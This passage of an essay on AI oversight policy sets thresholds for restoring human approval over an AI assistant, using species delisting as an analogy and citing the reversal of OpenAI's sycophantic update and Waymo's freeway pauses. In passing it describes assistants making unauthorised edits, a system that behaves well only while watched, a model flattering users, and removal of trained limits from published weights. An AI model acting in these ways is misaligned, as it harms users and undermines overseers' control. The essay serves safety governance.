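Suppose the operator can tolerate 8 unauthorised changes in 10,000 edits, and the rate is doubling every week. With daily checks and a one-day response, the operator can set the trigger at about 6.6 in 10,000. With checks every four weeks and a one-week response, the rate could double five times before the operator required approval again, so the trigger would have to be 0.25 in 10,000. That is probably lower than the rate at which the operator originally cleared the assistant.

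The three subjects in the federal guidance have fairly clear counterparts here. Residual threats include instructions hidden by outsiders in files the assistant reads. Early signs include blocked attempts by the assistant to make unauthorised changes, since these may increase before any harm occurs. The promises to verify are that the monitor is running and that somebody reads the sampled logs. Anthropic's disabled filters show why an operator should test this directly.

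The graded outcomes can also apply to AI systems. The table illustrates this for an assistant that makes 10,000 edits a day and made about one unauthorised change per 10,000 edits when it was cleared for less oversight.

| Monitoring result | Response |
|---|---|
| Up to two unauthorised changes in a day, none serious | Keep the clearance until its end date |
| Three or four in a day | Read more of the logs and look for a common cause |
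| Five or more in a day | Restore approval at once, then investigate |
| Irreversible harm to an outsider, or a monitor found switched off | Restore approval for every use, and require a complete new case before lifting it |

The threshold for restoring approval has to allow for chance variation. If unauthorised changes are independent and average one a day, three or more will occur about once every 12 days. An operator who restored approval each time would soon stop taking the trigger seriously. Five or more will occur by chance only about once in nine months, but if the true rate rose tenfold, there would be a 97 percent chance of reaching five on the first day.

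In the third row, the operator acts before investigating, whereas American officials investigate before they relist a species. Relisting imposes restrictions on many people and may take years to undo, so officials have good reason to be sure first. A few days of unnecessary approval burden an AI operator much less. For the same reason, a program could restore the approval requirement automatically when the count reaches the trigger, without anyone having to argue for it first. An outsider might deliberately set off such a trigger to slow the company down, but this would not reduce safety.

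Restoring a safeguard helps only if the safeguard still works. An operator who drops human approval may move the approvers to other jobs, and those who remain may forget what a dangerous edit looks like. The response lag then grows from minutes to weeks, though nobody decided it should. To prevent this, the operator could keep the approval software installed and a few people trained, and run a monthly drill by turning approval on for an hour without warning. Planting some dangerous edits during the drill would show whether the approvers still catch them. The operator should subtract the time lost to drills from the clearance's expected saving.

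### Separate levels for lifting and restoring

If an operator uses the same threshold to lift a safeguard and to restore it, a system close to that threshold will keep changing status. Suppose an AI assistant makes 70,000 edits a week, of which an average of seven are unauthorised. The operator requires approval for edits after any week with eight or more unauthorised changes, and lifts that requirement after a week with seven or fewer. The assistant's status will change about every other week by chance alone.

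The solution is to leave a gap between the two levels. If the operator lifts the approval requirement at seven or fewer but restores it only at 15 or more, chance alone will restore it about once in three years. The gap also slows the response to moderate problems. An assistant whose average rose to 12 a week would keep working without approval for about another month before a week with 15 or more. The operator should therefore set the restoring level first, based on the harm it can tolerate and the time it needs to respond, and then set the lifting level well below it.

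For a species the order is reversed, because a higher count is better. The warbler's recovery goal and its later floor were both 1,000 pairs, but the Service created a large gap in practice by waiting until the population was more than twice the goal before delisting it. The Red List's rules create a gap in time instead of numbers by requiring a five-year wait before a species moves to a safer category.

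If a system behaved well only when someone had to approve its actions, its record would improve as soon as approval returned and worsen each time approval ended. A rule based only on counts could then keep removing and restoring approval forever, even with a gap. After a reversal, the operator should also have to explain what went wrong, show that the cause is gone and run a new withdrawal trial.

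### Two reversals in practice

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how OpenAI reversed a ChatGPT update within days. The company released the update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily, even when they expressed doubts or anger that a friend might have questioned. By Sunday 27 April, user feedback and internal signals had convinced OpenAI that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that day as a partial remedy, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

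The response lag was short because OpenAI still had the old version and ran the model on its own computers. Detection before release had worked less well. The update had done well in the usual tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway. In the terms of the federal guidance, it gave too little weight to an early sign because the sign was qualitative. OpenAI later promised to block future releases over such concerns even when the other measurements looked good.

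The case shows how quickly a company can reverse a decision, but it does not test a decision to reduce oversight, because the update was a new version, not the removal of a safeguard.

On 11 November 2026, California withdrew permission for Waymo's driverless cars to use freeways after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026). Waymo, which says there were no injuries or collisions, then paused driverless freeway rides across the country. A week later, its cars were still giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

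This is close to the kind of reversal that a narrow clearance makes possible. The fault appeared on freeways, so the state withdrew freeway access without waiting for an injury and left the city service alone. It did this even though, by Waymo's own analysis, the company's cars had been in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles. An average over so many miles can be a poor measure of how the cars behave at a closed freeway, because they seldom meet one.

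It was also the second time in 2026 that Waymo had paused its freeway rides nationwide. If the same weakness caused both pauses, the company resumed too early after the first; if not, the second may only show that freeways are difficult in more than one way. Either way, it would be reasonable to ask for more evidence before a third start than before the second.

### Releases that nobody can reverse

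OpenAI could withdraw its update because users reached the model through OpenAI's service. Some developers instead publish a model's weights, which anyone can download, run on their own computers, copy and pass on. The developer can delete the original download or change the licence, but neither step removes copies people already have.

Publishing the weights also gives up most of the other safeguards. The developer no longer sees what users ask the model to do, so it cannot monitor for misconduct or count the tasks in which none occurred. It cannot require human approval or block a dangerous request. Users can retrain the model to ignore the limits the developer trained into it. If the developer later releases a safer version, many people will switch, but those who want the old version's dangerous abilities will keep it.

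The response lag *L* in the trigger formula is then infinite, so no recall will follow, however low the operator sets the level of misconduct that should lead to one. The same concern arises under the earlier rule for lifting a safeguard, because the developer cannot shorten the period of harm after publication.

Publishing weights still has good reasons behind it, because outside researchers can study the model closely and users do not depend on one company's prices or continued existence. If a model could do little harm even after someone removed all its limits, it matters little that nobody can recall it. The developer should test this by retraining a copy to remove the limits and measuring what it can then do. The developer could also offer the model through its own service for several months before publishing the weights, while it can still correct mistakes.

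If someone steals a model's weights, its developer is in the same position, but without the chance to choose the date or test the model first. A company that wants to rely on quick reversal for its other safeguards therefore has to keep the weights secure for as long as the model could do serious harm.
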